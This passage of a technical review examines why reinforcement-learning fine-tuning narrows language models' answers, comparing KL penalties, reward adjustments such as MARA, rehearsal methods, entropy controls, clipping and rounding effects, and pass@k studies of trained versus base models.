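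The penalty's pull during training is correspondingly weak. In the one-logit model, the penalty in effect subtracts β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from each answer's reward. When plain policy gradient has raised accuracy in the example to 90 per cent, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.15 on the two correct answers, the deductions at β = 0.001 are 0.0013 and 0.0004. The resulting pull towards the old ratio is about 140 times weaker than the drift away from it, and still about 30 times weaker at 99 per cent accuracy. The policy would therefore collapse first and then recover very slowly, if at all. Recovery might be faster in practice if the policy still samples the rarer answer, because optimisers such as Adam enlarge small gradients once the larger ones have faded.

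Dymetman adds that a real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, even with unlimited training. Training then favours whichever imperfect policy scores highest on the objective. In his example, three answers are correct and two are wrong. One candidate policy is 93 per cent accurate and nearly keeps the reference model's balance among the correct answers, while another is 98 per cent accurate but puts a probability of 0.88 on a single answer. The second scores higher whenever β is below about 0.064. This supports his claim that lowering β pushes a limited model towards a few reliable answers, although the evidence so far is a calculation and a toy experiment.

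### Reverse and forward KL

Many researchers attribute lost diversity to the direction of the divergence. KL(π ‖ p), the reverse KL from a policy to a target distribution p, averages over the policy's answers. If the policy gives zero probability to a group of good answers, that group contributes nothing to the average. KL(p ‖ π), the forward KL, averages over the target's answers and grows without limit as the policy's probability on any of them approaches zero. *TMPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for diffusion models, formalizes this account. Reverse KL is usually called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of the distribution, and forward KL is called mass-covering.

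The textbook illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks. Minimizing reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimizing forward KL stretches it across both. When GX-Chen and colleagues instead fitted a distribution that could take any shape, both divergences recovered both peaks. The choice between forward and reverse KL matters when the policy cannot match the target, but otherwise the target's shape determines which answers the policy keeps producing.

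A forward-KL penalty also differs from a forward-KL fit. Reward minus β KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the same objective, up to constants, as a reverse-KL fit to G. Replacing the penalty with β KL(π_ref ‖ π) gives another optimum,

G_forward(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a number just above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, training on this objective does not follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. A true forward-KL fit to G would be maximum-likelihood training on samples from G, which are hard to obtain. Filtered fine-tuning comes close to it. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead builds a target over the rollouts in each group, but a solution missing from the group is missing from that target too.

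The forward-KL penalty also preserves the reference model's probability ratios between answers with equal rewards, but the two penalties differ greatly when rewards are unequal. The table gives the probability of the worse answer when two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 0.9 and 1.0.

| β | Reverse-KL penalty | Forward-KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.000045 | 0.048 |
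| 0.001 | 4 × 10^−44 | 0.005 |

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that coverage depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities, and less on the type of KL. In the table, however, the type still makes a difference at small β. Both penalties concentrate the policy, but under forward KL a user might still find the worse answer in a few hundred samples. This protection is limited, since *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that one strategy also dominates under a fixed forward-KL penalty once the reward gap is large relative to β.

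### Changing the reward to change the target

If the target decides coverage, a trainer can choose a more even one. The method of GX-Chen and colleagues, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), does this by adjusting the rewards of good answers. In each batch it selects an anchor z, the answer with the highest reference probability among those whose reward reaches a threshold. Every answer y above the threshold then receives

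R(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

and rewards below the threshold stay the same. In the optimum, the extra term cancels the reference probability, so all good answers have equal probability. The change in reward can be tiny. An answer half as likely as the anchor gets an extra 0.07 at β = 0.1 and 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

In the first test, Qwen2.5-3B had to output a random integer, 1 or 2, and received a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Under an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs settled on a single number, usually 1, which the base model favoured. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers almost equally often and still learned the format. The frozen ratios cannot explain the ordinary runs that settled on 2. Those runs seem to result from drift and chance during training, which a small penalty is too weak to stop.

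In the second test, Qwen3-1.7B was trained on chat prompts with a learned reward model. All the training runs in the table used GRPO or RLOO, a related method whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. The second column gives the score from a separate reward model on new prompts, and the third gives the average number of distinct kinds of answer in ten samples. Both columns include standard errors.

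| Training | Reward on new prompts | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 1.17 ± 0.08 | 4.01 ± 0.25 |
| GRPO | 1.32 ± 0.10 | 3.96 ± 0.25 |
| RLOO | 1.28 ± 0.10 | 3.88 ± 0.24 |
| RLOO with MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 ± 0.10 | 4.14 ± 0.23 |
| RLOO with MARA, forward KL | 1.60 ± 0.11 | 4.62 ± 0.26 |

With reverse KL, MARA produces more distinct answers than RLOO by about one standard error. The gain is larger with forward KL, but the comparison has no forward-KL run with ordinary rewards, so some of that gain may come from forward KL rather than MARA. Diversity measured with embeddings was lower after every kind of training than in the base model.

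MARA's results were also modest in a third test, on language models that design drug molecules. On one task, MARA found 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules within 10,000 reward evaluations, while the standard algorithm found 6,569. On a second task, the counts were 5,635 and 5,433. When the reward had twice the weight, the standard algorithm found more than MARA on the second task. MARA did not consistently improve measures of broad structural variety.

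MARA equalises probability across individual texts, so a method with more acceptable wordings would get a larger share at the optimum. The bonus also grows with length, because longer texts usually have lower probabilities. If each token has an average log-probability of −0.5, an answer 200 tokens longer than the anchor earns an extra 0.1 at β = 0.001, whether or not it contains a new idea. The calculation also fails if a trainer adds the bonus before GRPO's normalisation. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation would scale those differences to a standard deviation of one, however small β was.

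### Rehearsing old answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that the direction of the KL penalty is a cause of collapse, and they report better results with mass-covering divergences. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight answers to each training question from the base model. It classes a question as easy if at least six of the answers are correct for Llama, or seven for Qwen, and classes the rest as hard. The model trains for reward on the hard questions, with no divergence penalty. On the easy ones, it trains only to stay close to the base model, using stored correct answers.

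In the forward-KL version, DPH-F, this second part amounts to ordinary maximum-likelihood training on the stored answers. DPH-JS replaces forward KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The researchers also tried α-divergences, which range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries for BIRD, a collection of questions about databases, then tested it on BIRD, on a second collection called Spider, and on mathematics. The first figure in each pair is the accuracy of one answer built by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the second is pass@16. The last column averages pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks, with k between 8 and 64. All figures are percentages.

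| Training | BIRD | Spider | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 / 75.0 | 71.0 / 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO without a penalty | 58.5 / 67.7 | 73.0 / 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse-KL penalty | 60.0 / 71.8 | 71.0 / 80.6 | 48.45 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.2 | 60.1 / 69.1 | 75.4 / 80.1 | 57.90 |
| DPH-F | 60.4 / 71.6 | 77.4 / 85.7 | 60.98 |
| DPH-JS | 62.8 / 72.4 | 76.0 / 84.1 | 60.23 |

Both versions beat GRPO on every measure, but neither kept the base model's pass@16 on BIRD or Spider. On BIRD, DPH-F did no better than the reverse-KL penalty at 16 attempts, and its advantage appeared mainly on tasks outside the training data. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, average pass@k was 70.39 per cent for DPH-F, 70.74 for DPH-JS and 67.71 for GRPO. Average accuracy per attempt was 41.38 per cent for DPH-F, 42.33 for DPH-JS and 41.43 for GRPO, so only DPH-JS improved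 on GRPO on both measures.

In a smaller experiment that measured variety more directly, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote database queries in five styles, then trained it further and drew 32 samples per question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most answers were in one style. A forward-KL penalty preserved much more of the mixture.

The reverse-KL and DPH-F runs differ in more than the direction of the KL penalty. The reverse-KL run trained for reward on all questions with a penalty throughout, while DPH-F separated the questions and replayed stored answers. The α-divergence runs are a better test of direction because they used the same split as DPH-F. From α = 0.2 to forward KL, pass@16 on Spider rose steadily from 80.1 to 85.7 per cent, so direction seems to matter there. On mathematics, the run at α = 0.2, which is close to reverse KL, recovered most of the loss, which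 suggests that most of the recovery came from the split and the stored answers.

When the researchers strengthened rehearsal by applying both kinds of training to every question, pass@16 on BIRD reached 76.6 per cent, above the base model, but single-answer accuracy fell to 57.4 per cent, below GRPO. *SAGE* (2026) reviews other attempts to weaken or replace the usual penalty and reports that pass@k can similarly improve while training becomes less stable or pass@1 falls.

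### Do the two papers conflict?

The results are compatible because the two groups study different objectives. GX-Chen and colleagues analyze a reward and a penalty applied to the same prompt, whereas DPH-RL applies only the penalty on easier questions and only the reward on harder ones. On the easier questions, the best policy reproduces the base model's correct answers because there is no reward to magnify small differences. Neither group's results imply that adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward would keep every solution.

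The two groups do disagree about the cause of collapse. Li and colleagues hold that reverse KL actively narrows the policy, but their own runs without any penalty also collapsed, and the optimum under reverse KL keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. A better explanation for the benefit of DPH-F is where its samples come from. In the one-logit model, suppose a correct answer has a reference probability of 0.1 but its current probability has fallen to 0.001. The remaining probability is on an answer with a reference probability of 0.2. For the same β, a forward-KL penalty pushes the correct answer's logit up 16 times as hard as a reverse-KL penalty, or about 7,600 times as hard if the current probability is one in a million. The forward-KL push stays near β × 0.1 however rare the answer becomes, and because it is computed from stored answers, the policy doesn't have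 to produce that answer again first.

The labels "reverse" and "forward" can also be misleading. GRPO code usually estimates the reverse KL from each sampled token as u − log u − 1, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. Yao and colleagues note that the gradient of this term is (1 − u) ∇ log π. When it is averaged over the policy's own samples, the ∇ log π part vanishes and the −u ∇ log π part becomes −Σ π_ref ∇ log π, which is the gradient of the forward KL at that position. The reverse-KL baseline of Li and colleagues follows the standard GRPO implementation, so it may have had a forward-KL gradient too. But it relied on the policy's own rollouts, so a token with a reference probability of 0.1 and a current probability of one in a million would get an enormous correction about once in a million draws and none otherwise.

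This common penalty also leaves out how an early token changes which continuations follow, and therefore how far the rest of the answer departs from the reference model. Yao and colleagues include that later departure in each token's weight. In their main large-model experiment on mathematics, this raised pass@16 and kept entropy higher than the usual penalty did. Some failures of KL penalties may therefore come from how trainers compute them.

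### Probabilities too small to sample

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly notes that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the KL-regularised optimum. It concludes that the trained generator cannot collapse to one answer or a few, but this property provides little protection against collapse. A softmax over finite logits never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, with or without a penalty, so every collapsed language model in the experiments above also gave every answer some probability.

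A penalty preserves an answer in practice only if the answer is likely to appear in the number of samples a user can draw. If two answers have equal reference probabilities and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one is e^100 times as likely at β = 0.001, so no feasible amount of sampling would produce the worse one. For the worse answer to appear once in 256 samples on average, β must be at least about 0.018. Li and colleagues found that their reverse-KL runs learned no better than DAPO, the GRPO variant without a penalty, once the coefficient exceeded 0.02. In that setting, a penalty strong enough for slightly worse answers to appear in a few hundred samples would be close to the strength at which it stopped improving learning.

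## Why does token entropy fall, and does holding it up keep solutions diverse?

A trainer can also try to preserve diversity without an old model by monitoring the policy's token entropy and counteracting any fall. Several such methods are based on the same formula for how a small update changes entropy.

### The change in entropy as a covariance

If each probability at one position changes by a small amount Δp_v, the entropy H changes by −Σ Δp_v log p_v, because the Δp_v sum to zero and the other term in the derivative vanishes. Substituting the earlier formula for Δp_v after a small change in the logits gives

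ΔH ≈ −Σ p_v log p_v (Δz_v − Σ p_u Δz_u) = −Cov(log p, Δz)

The covariance weights each token by its probability. Entropy falls when the logits that rise belong mostly to tokens that were already likely.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, adapt this result from a 2025 post by Jiacai Liu. They insert the average logit changes of two algorithms, which are ηp_vA_v for plain policy gradient and ηA_v for natural policy gradient, where A_v is the advantage of token v:

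plain policy gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, pA)

natural policy gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log p, A)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only one of them leads to a correct answer. The table gives the change in entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

| Correct token | Plain policy gradient | Natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
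| First (0.6) | −0.08η | −0.23η |
| Second (0.3) | +0.06η | +0.09η |
| Third (0.1) | +0.02η | +0.14η |

The signs match the earlier rule that rewarding the most likely token narrows the distribution and rewarding an unlikely one widens it. Entropy therefore falls during training if likelier tokens tend to be better, which is usually true in a pretrained model that is right more often when it is confident.

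Cui and colleagues checked the formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole answer as one action and making one update per batch. The covariance started large and stayed positive throughout, and the fall in entropy from step to step followed a similar curve. The covariance was higher on prompts the model often solved.

The formula predicts no change when every token has the same advantage. The distribution in the earlier three-token example narrowed under a constant reward because of the size of the step, which a first-order formula leaves out.

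### How early training uses up entropy

Cui and colleagues measured entropy while training 11 base models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics or code without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. On average, 73 per cent of the total fall in entropy and 76 per cent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, 94 per cent of the fall and 93 per cent of the gain had occurred.

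Within a run, accuracy R followed entropy closely enough for a curve with two fitted constants:

R = −a exp(H) + b

For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code. GRPO and two other algorithms gave the same curve for the same model and data. At zero entropy, the formula gives an accuracy of b − a, which Cui and colleagues interpret as a ceiling. In their account, the policy gains reward by losing entropy and stops improving when none is left.

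The good fit does not establish that account. In these runs, accuracy rises quickly and entropy falls quickly before both level off, so a smooth curve with two constants would probably fit even if neither change caused the other. Higher accuracy also tends to lower entropy by itself. Cui and colleagues say the relationship may not be universal, because others have seen different entropy patterns with other starting models or with off-policy training data.

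In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised accuracy without a lasting fall in entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and passed that of the run without the bonus.

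They also measured the rank correlation between entropy and benchmark scores. All the training data was mathematical. On five mathematics benchmarks, the correlation was between −0.15 and 0.42 for average accuracy and between 0.13 and 0.59 for pass@64. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the correlation with average accuracy was −0.89, and on IFEval, a test of following instructions, it was 0.63. Lower entropy therefore tended to accompany higher scores on code and lower scores on following instructions, but it was almost no guide to accuracy on most of the mathematics benchmarks.

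### How clipping lowers entropy

Part of the fall in entropy comes from GRPO's clipping rule, not from the reward. The rule uses the ratio of a sampled token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. It sets an upper limit of 1 + ε_high on this ratio for rewarded tokens and a lower limit of 1 − ε_low for penalised ones. Both ε_high and ε_low are usually set to 0.2.

The upper limit mainly affects unlikely tokens. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible. The upper limit therefore cuts short updates that raise entropy by rewarding unlikely tokens. The lower limit also mainly affects unlikely tokens, because a penalty changes their probability by a larger fraction, but it cuts short updates that lower entropy.

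*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proves these effects for a small step in a policy with one logit per token, if one token has nearly all the probability. Language models often meet this condition. In one run with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 per cent of positions at the start and at 92 per cent after 360 steps. With randomly initialised weights, which give a nearly uniform policy, clipping had no consistent effect on entropy.

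Park and colleagues then trained models on random rewards, for which the unclipped updates cancel on average. With both limits at 0.2, entropy still fell in Qwen, Llama and OLMo models because the upper limit lowered it more than the lower limit raised it. They found the same imbalance when they copied one partly trained Qwen2.5-3B, with its optimiser state, and changed only the clipping in the next update. Enabling the upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0015 nats, and enabling the lower limit raised it by about 0.0006 nats.

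Raising ε_high lets rewarded but unlikely tokens gain more probability before the rule stops them. DAPO uses 0.28 instead of 0.2, a change known as clip-higher. In Jin and colleagues' runs, this change alone raised the reported entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. Removing both limits raised it only to 0.067, presumably because the policy also lost the protection of the lower limit.

Park and colleagues tested the effect on accuracy with three runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct per setting. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with standard deviations across runs.

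| Clipping | Accuracy per attempt | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 0.2 | 38.0 ± 1.0 | 53.5 ± 2.7 |
| No upper limit | 38.2 ± 3.1 | 58.5 ± 2.6 |
| No lower limit | 35.6 ± 1.8 | 50.2 ± 4.7 |

Removing the upper limit improved pass@32 by five points without lowering average accuracy. On MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, results under both altered settings varied by more than 11 points between runs, so the changes may have made training less stable.

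Clipping cannot explain all of the fall in entropy. Jin and colleagues also ran GRPO with one update per batch, so clipping never took effect, and entropy still dropped from about 0.37 to 0.12, compared with 0.023 when they used two updates. Park and colleagues also saw entropy fall when they trained with true rewards and no upper clipping limit.

### Rounding errors

The number format a trainer uses can make the clipping rule stricter for rewards than for penalties. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, before computing the ratio. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* that this rounding makes the ratio too large on average. In their measurements, tokens reached the upper limit more often and the lower limit less often than with exact arithmetic, which is the opposite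 of what clip-higher is meant to achieve.

The average error seems too small to account for this. If rounding errors are independent, it is about 0.03 per cent even for a token with a log-probability near −10. The coarseness of BF16 is a more likely cause. Between log-probabilities of −4 and −8, it can store only multiples of 1/32, so the computed log-ratio moves in steps of 0.031. One step, at 0.1875, is just above the upper limit of log 1.2, or 0.182, so rounding often pushes a token's log-ratio past the limit early. Another step, at −0.219, is just short of the lower limit of log 0.8, or −0.223, so the log-ratio often has to fall to about −0.25 before the rule applies.

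Petrenko and colleagues corrected the problem by computing the ratio in full precision and training in FP16, a 16-bit format with more digits and a smaller range. They tested the correction with Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model completes everyday tasks by operating apps through code. Entropy under DAPO collapsed before the correction and rose rapidly after it. Rounding may therefore have caused some reported collapses, and algorithms are hard to compare when their number formats differ.

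### Adding entropy to the objective

The oldest remedy is to add α times the policy's entropy to the reward. When the entropy is taken over whole answers, this is the same, apart from a constant, as a KL penalty towards a reference model that gives every possible answer equal probability. At the optimum, each correct answer is exp(1/α) times as likely as each wrong one, but there are far more wrong answers.

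Suppose a problem has four correct answers and a million wrong ones. The optimal policy is correct 99.95 per cent of the time when the entropy bonus has weight α = 0.05, but only 8 per cent when α = 0.1. The bonus had the same weakness in the small simulation by Peng and colleagues, where it kept every rewarded sequence but cut accuracy to 0.48.

Language-model training is similarly sensitive to the coefficient, although the bonus usually applies to tokens. In Cui and colleagues' runs, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but did not improve accuracy. A KL penalty towards the starting model also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

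### Controls that act on selected tokens

Because a uniform bonus is hard to tune, Cui and colleagues intervene only on the tokens that contribute most to the fall. For each token in a batch, they subtract the batch average from its log-probability and from its advantage, then multiply the two differences. The product averages 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02 per cent. They use it in two methods:

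- Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens whose product lies between 1 and 5, up to 0.02 per cent of the batch, and removes their gradients.
- KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest products, 0.2 per cent of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02 per cent for the 32-billion one. It penalises them for moving away from the policy that produced the rollouts.

The table gives the mean of seven mathematics scores for each method, in per cent. The averages printed in the paper differ from these means by up to 1.3 points.

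| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.1 | 45.2 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 39.8 | 46.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 41.7 | 50.6 |
| KL-Cov | 41.1 | 51.6 |

Once entropy under GRPO had levelled off, entropy under KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. But Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy they maintained and the model's performance, so the best level remains unknown.

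Jin and colleagues instead adjust the weight of all tokens with positive advantages, a method called positive-advantage reweighting. In their most accurate version, the weight starts at 0. It drops by 0.05 whenever entropy is below a target of 0.2 and otherwise rises by 0.05, staying between 0 and 1. They chose positive advantages because training only on these tokens produced the lowest entropy of all their runs, 0.015, while training only on tokens with negative advantages produced the highest, 0.88. The method is an adjustable form of the negative-heavy training that Zhu and colleagues studied.

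Their comparison of controls on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is broader than Cui and colleagues', and its results are less favourable. Each pair of numbers in the table gives average accuracy and pass@64, in per cent, and "other tasks" are LiveCodeBench and IFEval. The runs used four updates per batch unless the table lists a different number.

| Training | Entropy | Mathematics | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
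| None (base model) | (not given) | 20.4 / 68.4 | 13.2 / 55.3 |
| GRPO, one update | 0.118 | 44.1 / 74.4 | 19.0 / 53.2 |
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 / 71.3 | 21.1 / 52.5 |
| Clip-higher | 0.539 | 44.0 / 73.8 | 18.6 / 49.3 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 / 73.8 | 18.0 / 51.1 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 / 75.8 | 19.5 / 51.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 / 74.4 | 19.2 / 51.6 |
| Positive-advantage reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 / 73.2 | 19.4 / 50.0 |

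Every control improved pass@64 on mathematics by about two to five points over GRPO with the same number of updates, but none changed average accuracy by more than 1.5 points. On the other tasks, every control did worse than GRPO on both measures. Making only one update per batch gave a higher pass@64 on mathematics than most of the controls. Removing the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave the same average accuracy as Clip-Cov, but a pass@64 2.7 points lower. Selecting tokens by covariance may help when the model gets many attempts, but on this model it didn't improve accuracy on the first attempt.

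### Feedback controllers

A fixed setting can let entropy fall in one run and rise without limit in another. Petrenko and colleagues therefore measure entropy at the start of training and adjust the strength of the control at each iteration. In one of their methods, REPO, each token's advantage becomes

A − β(log p − average log p)

where the average is over the policy's next-token distribution. The change raises the advantage of unlikely tokens and lowers that of likely ones. In one version, REPO-D, β is proportional to the predicted fall in entropy at that position. This is equivalent to an entropy bonus estimated from the sampled tokens, so it too can raise the probability of useless tokens.

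Another version, REPO-R, sets β to ζ|A|. At the largest permitted ζ, 0.05, a token whose log-probability is 4 below average receives 20 per cent more reward when the answer is correct and 20 per cent less penalty when it is wrong. When all answers in a group earn the same reward, A is zero, so the adjustment is too, whereas an ordinary entropy bonus would still apply. The controller doubles ζ when entropy is below its starting value and halves it when entropy is above that value. If ζ becomes very small, its sign flips, so the method can also reduce entropy.

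Their second method, ADAPO, adjusts the upper clipping limit instead. The limit starts at 0.28, as in DAPO. The trainer multiplies it by 1.05 when entropy is below its starting value and by 0.95 when entropy is above that value, keeping the limit between 0.2 and 0.32.

REPO-R scored higher than GRPO, and ADAPO higher than DAPO, on both AppWorld and competition mathematics. REPO-R and ADAPO also held entropy steady. But the best AppWorld result came from RLOO without any entropy control. Trained this way, with one update per batch and FP16, Qwen3-32B completed 79 per cent of the normal test tasks and 71 per cent of the harder ones. Entropy controls are therefore most useful for reusing each batch for several updates or generating rollouts while training continues.

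### High entropy without diverse answers

All these controls assume that entropy measures something worth keeping. For whole answers, one can test this by splitting the entropy into three parts:

H(π) = h(m) + m H(q) + (1 − m) H(r)

Here m is the correct mass, q is the within-correct distribution, r is the distribution over wrong answers, and h(m) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. Only the middle term measures diversity among correct answers. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 on two correct answers and 0.7 on a wrong one, the total entropy is 1.16 bits. Natural policy gradient moves this policy towards 0.667, 0.333 and 0, which lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits without changing the balance between the correct answers. Conversely, two policies with equal entropy can differ in how many correct answers they give, as in the earlier example with four results.

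As accuracy approaches 100 per cent, the first and last terms approach zero, so a trainer who holds whole-answer entropy constant forces variety among correct texts, though those texts can differ only in wording. The controls above also maintain average token entropy, which can rise even as answers become more alike.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found such cases by drawing 32 answers per problem from published models before and after reinforcement learning. They computed answer entropy from the final results alone. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks and lists the value before training first.

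| Trained model | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5 → 65.4 | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0 → 61.3 | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2 → 75.2 | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2 → 74.7 | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |

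Token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO, both trained with a raised upper clipping limit, even though their final answers became more alike. It fell in AceReason and Skywork, which both started from the same model. Skywork ended with lower token entropy than AceReason but higher entropy across its final answers. Wu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning might add points of uncertainty. That could explain the rise in DAPO, but ProRL's responses became shorter. Multiplying average token entropy by average response length gives a rough figure for the total uncertainty in a response, which rose more than fivefold for DAPO and fell by about a quarter for ProRL.

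Answer entropy also counts wrong answers, so some of its fall reflects higher accuracy. On AMC23, DAPO's accuracy rose from 55 to 93 per cent, which leaves little room for its answers to differ. Accuracy is a less convincing explanation on MATH500, where it rose by only five points while answer entropy fell from 0.68 to 0.26. The comparison shows that higher token entropy did not lead to a wider range of answers, but it does not show how many methods the models still use.

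### What entropy control can protect

Higher entropy helps most clearly when a model is sampled repeatedly. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with 15 combinations of clipping limits and found that entropy was strongly associated with pass@32 on grade-school arithmetic but had no clear relationship with average accuracy. The moderate pass@64 gains in Jin and colleagues' comparison fit this pattern.

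Higher entropy may also make it easier to train a model on a second task. Petrenko and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and then on AppWorld, and also in the reverse order, with three runs each. Models first trained with GRPO did poorly on the second task, while those trained with DAPO, and especially REPO-R, continued to learn. If a policy still samples several tokens at a position, training can reinforce the ones that a new reward favours. But the algorithms differ in more than entropy, so these runs do not prove that entropy caused the whole difference.

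Controlling token entropy cannot determine which alternatives survive, because entropy does not distinguish a choice between synonyms from a choice between solution methods. Average entropy over thousands of tokens can stay constant even if the model stops choosing one method at a single early token. Jin and colleagues found that runs with higher entropy produced more varied responses, but varied responses can still share a method. To preserve different solutions reliably, a trainer would need a signal that distinguishes them from one another and from wrong answers.

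## Do trained models solve fewer problems, or find fewer solutions, when given many attempts?

Researchers test which answers a model can still produce after training by sampling it hundreds or thousands of times per problem and comparing the results with those of its starting model. They count either the problems the model solves at least once, as pass@k does, or the different correct solutions it finds for one problem. Most of the published evidence is about the number of problems solved.

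### The study that started the debate

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR gives a model new reasoning abilities or only helps it find answers it could already produce. They reasoned that if training adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than its starting model even when both get many attempts.

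| Task | Starting models | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters), Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Visual reasoning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

The models answered each problem 128 times on most of the mathematics sets and 1,024 times on AIME 2024 and AMC23. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models gained more from extra attempts and overtook them on every mathematics benchmark, typically after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, two trained models led their base models by nearly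 30 points with one attempt but fell behind with more. Code and visual reasoning showed the same pattern.

In a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those problems, on 821 others from the same collection, and on MATH500. Each pair in the table gives pass@1 and pass@256 as percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH500 |
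|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By the end of training, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 held-out problems than it had at the start. Most of that loss came after step 150, when single-attempt accuracy on these problems was rising only slowly. The earlier loss was small, and some algorithms avoided it. Across the 150-step GRPO model and models trained with five other algorithms, pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0 to 69.7 per cent, compared with 69.1 per cent for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model.

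Lower entropy explains only part of the gap. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved a little but stayed below the base model's. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 barely changed pass@1 but made pass@128 much lower.

They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can solve. In one comparison on AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 questions, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each token of a text. On two AIME questions, the trained model's answers had about the same perplexity under the base model as the base model's own more typical answers. This is limited evidence for their conclusion, because an answer can have low perplexity and still be practically impossible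 to sample. A 1,000-token answer with an average probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 10^−46. The test also covers only two questions.

### Problems kept, gained and lost

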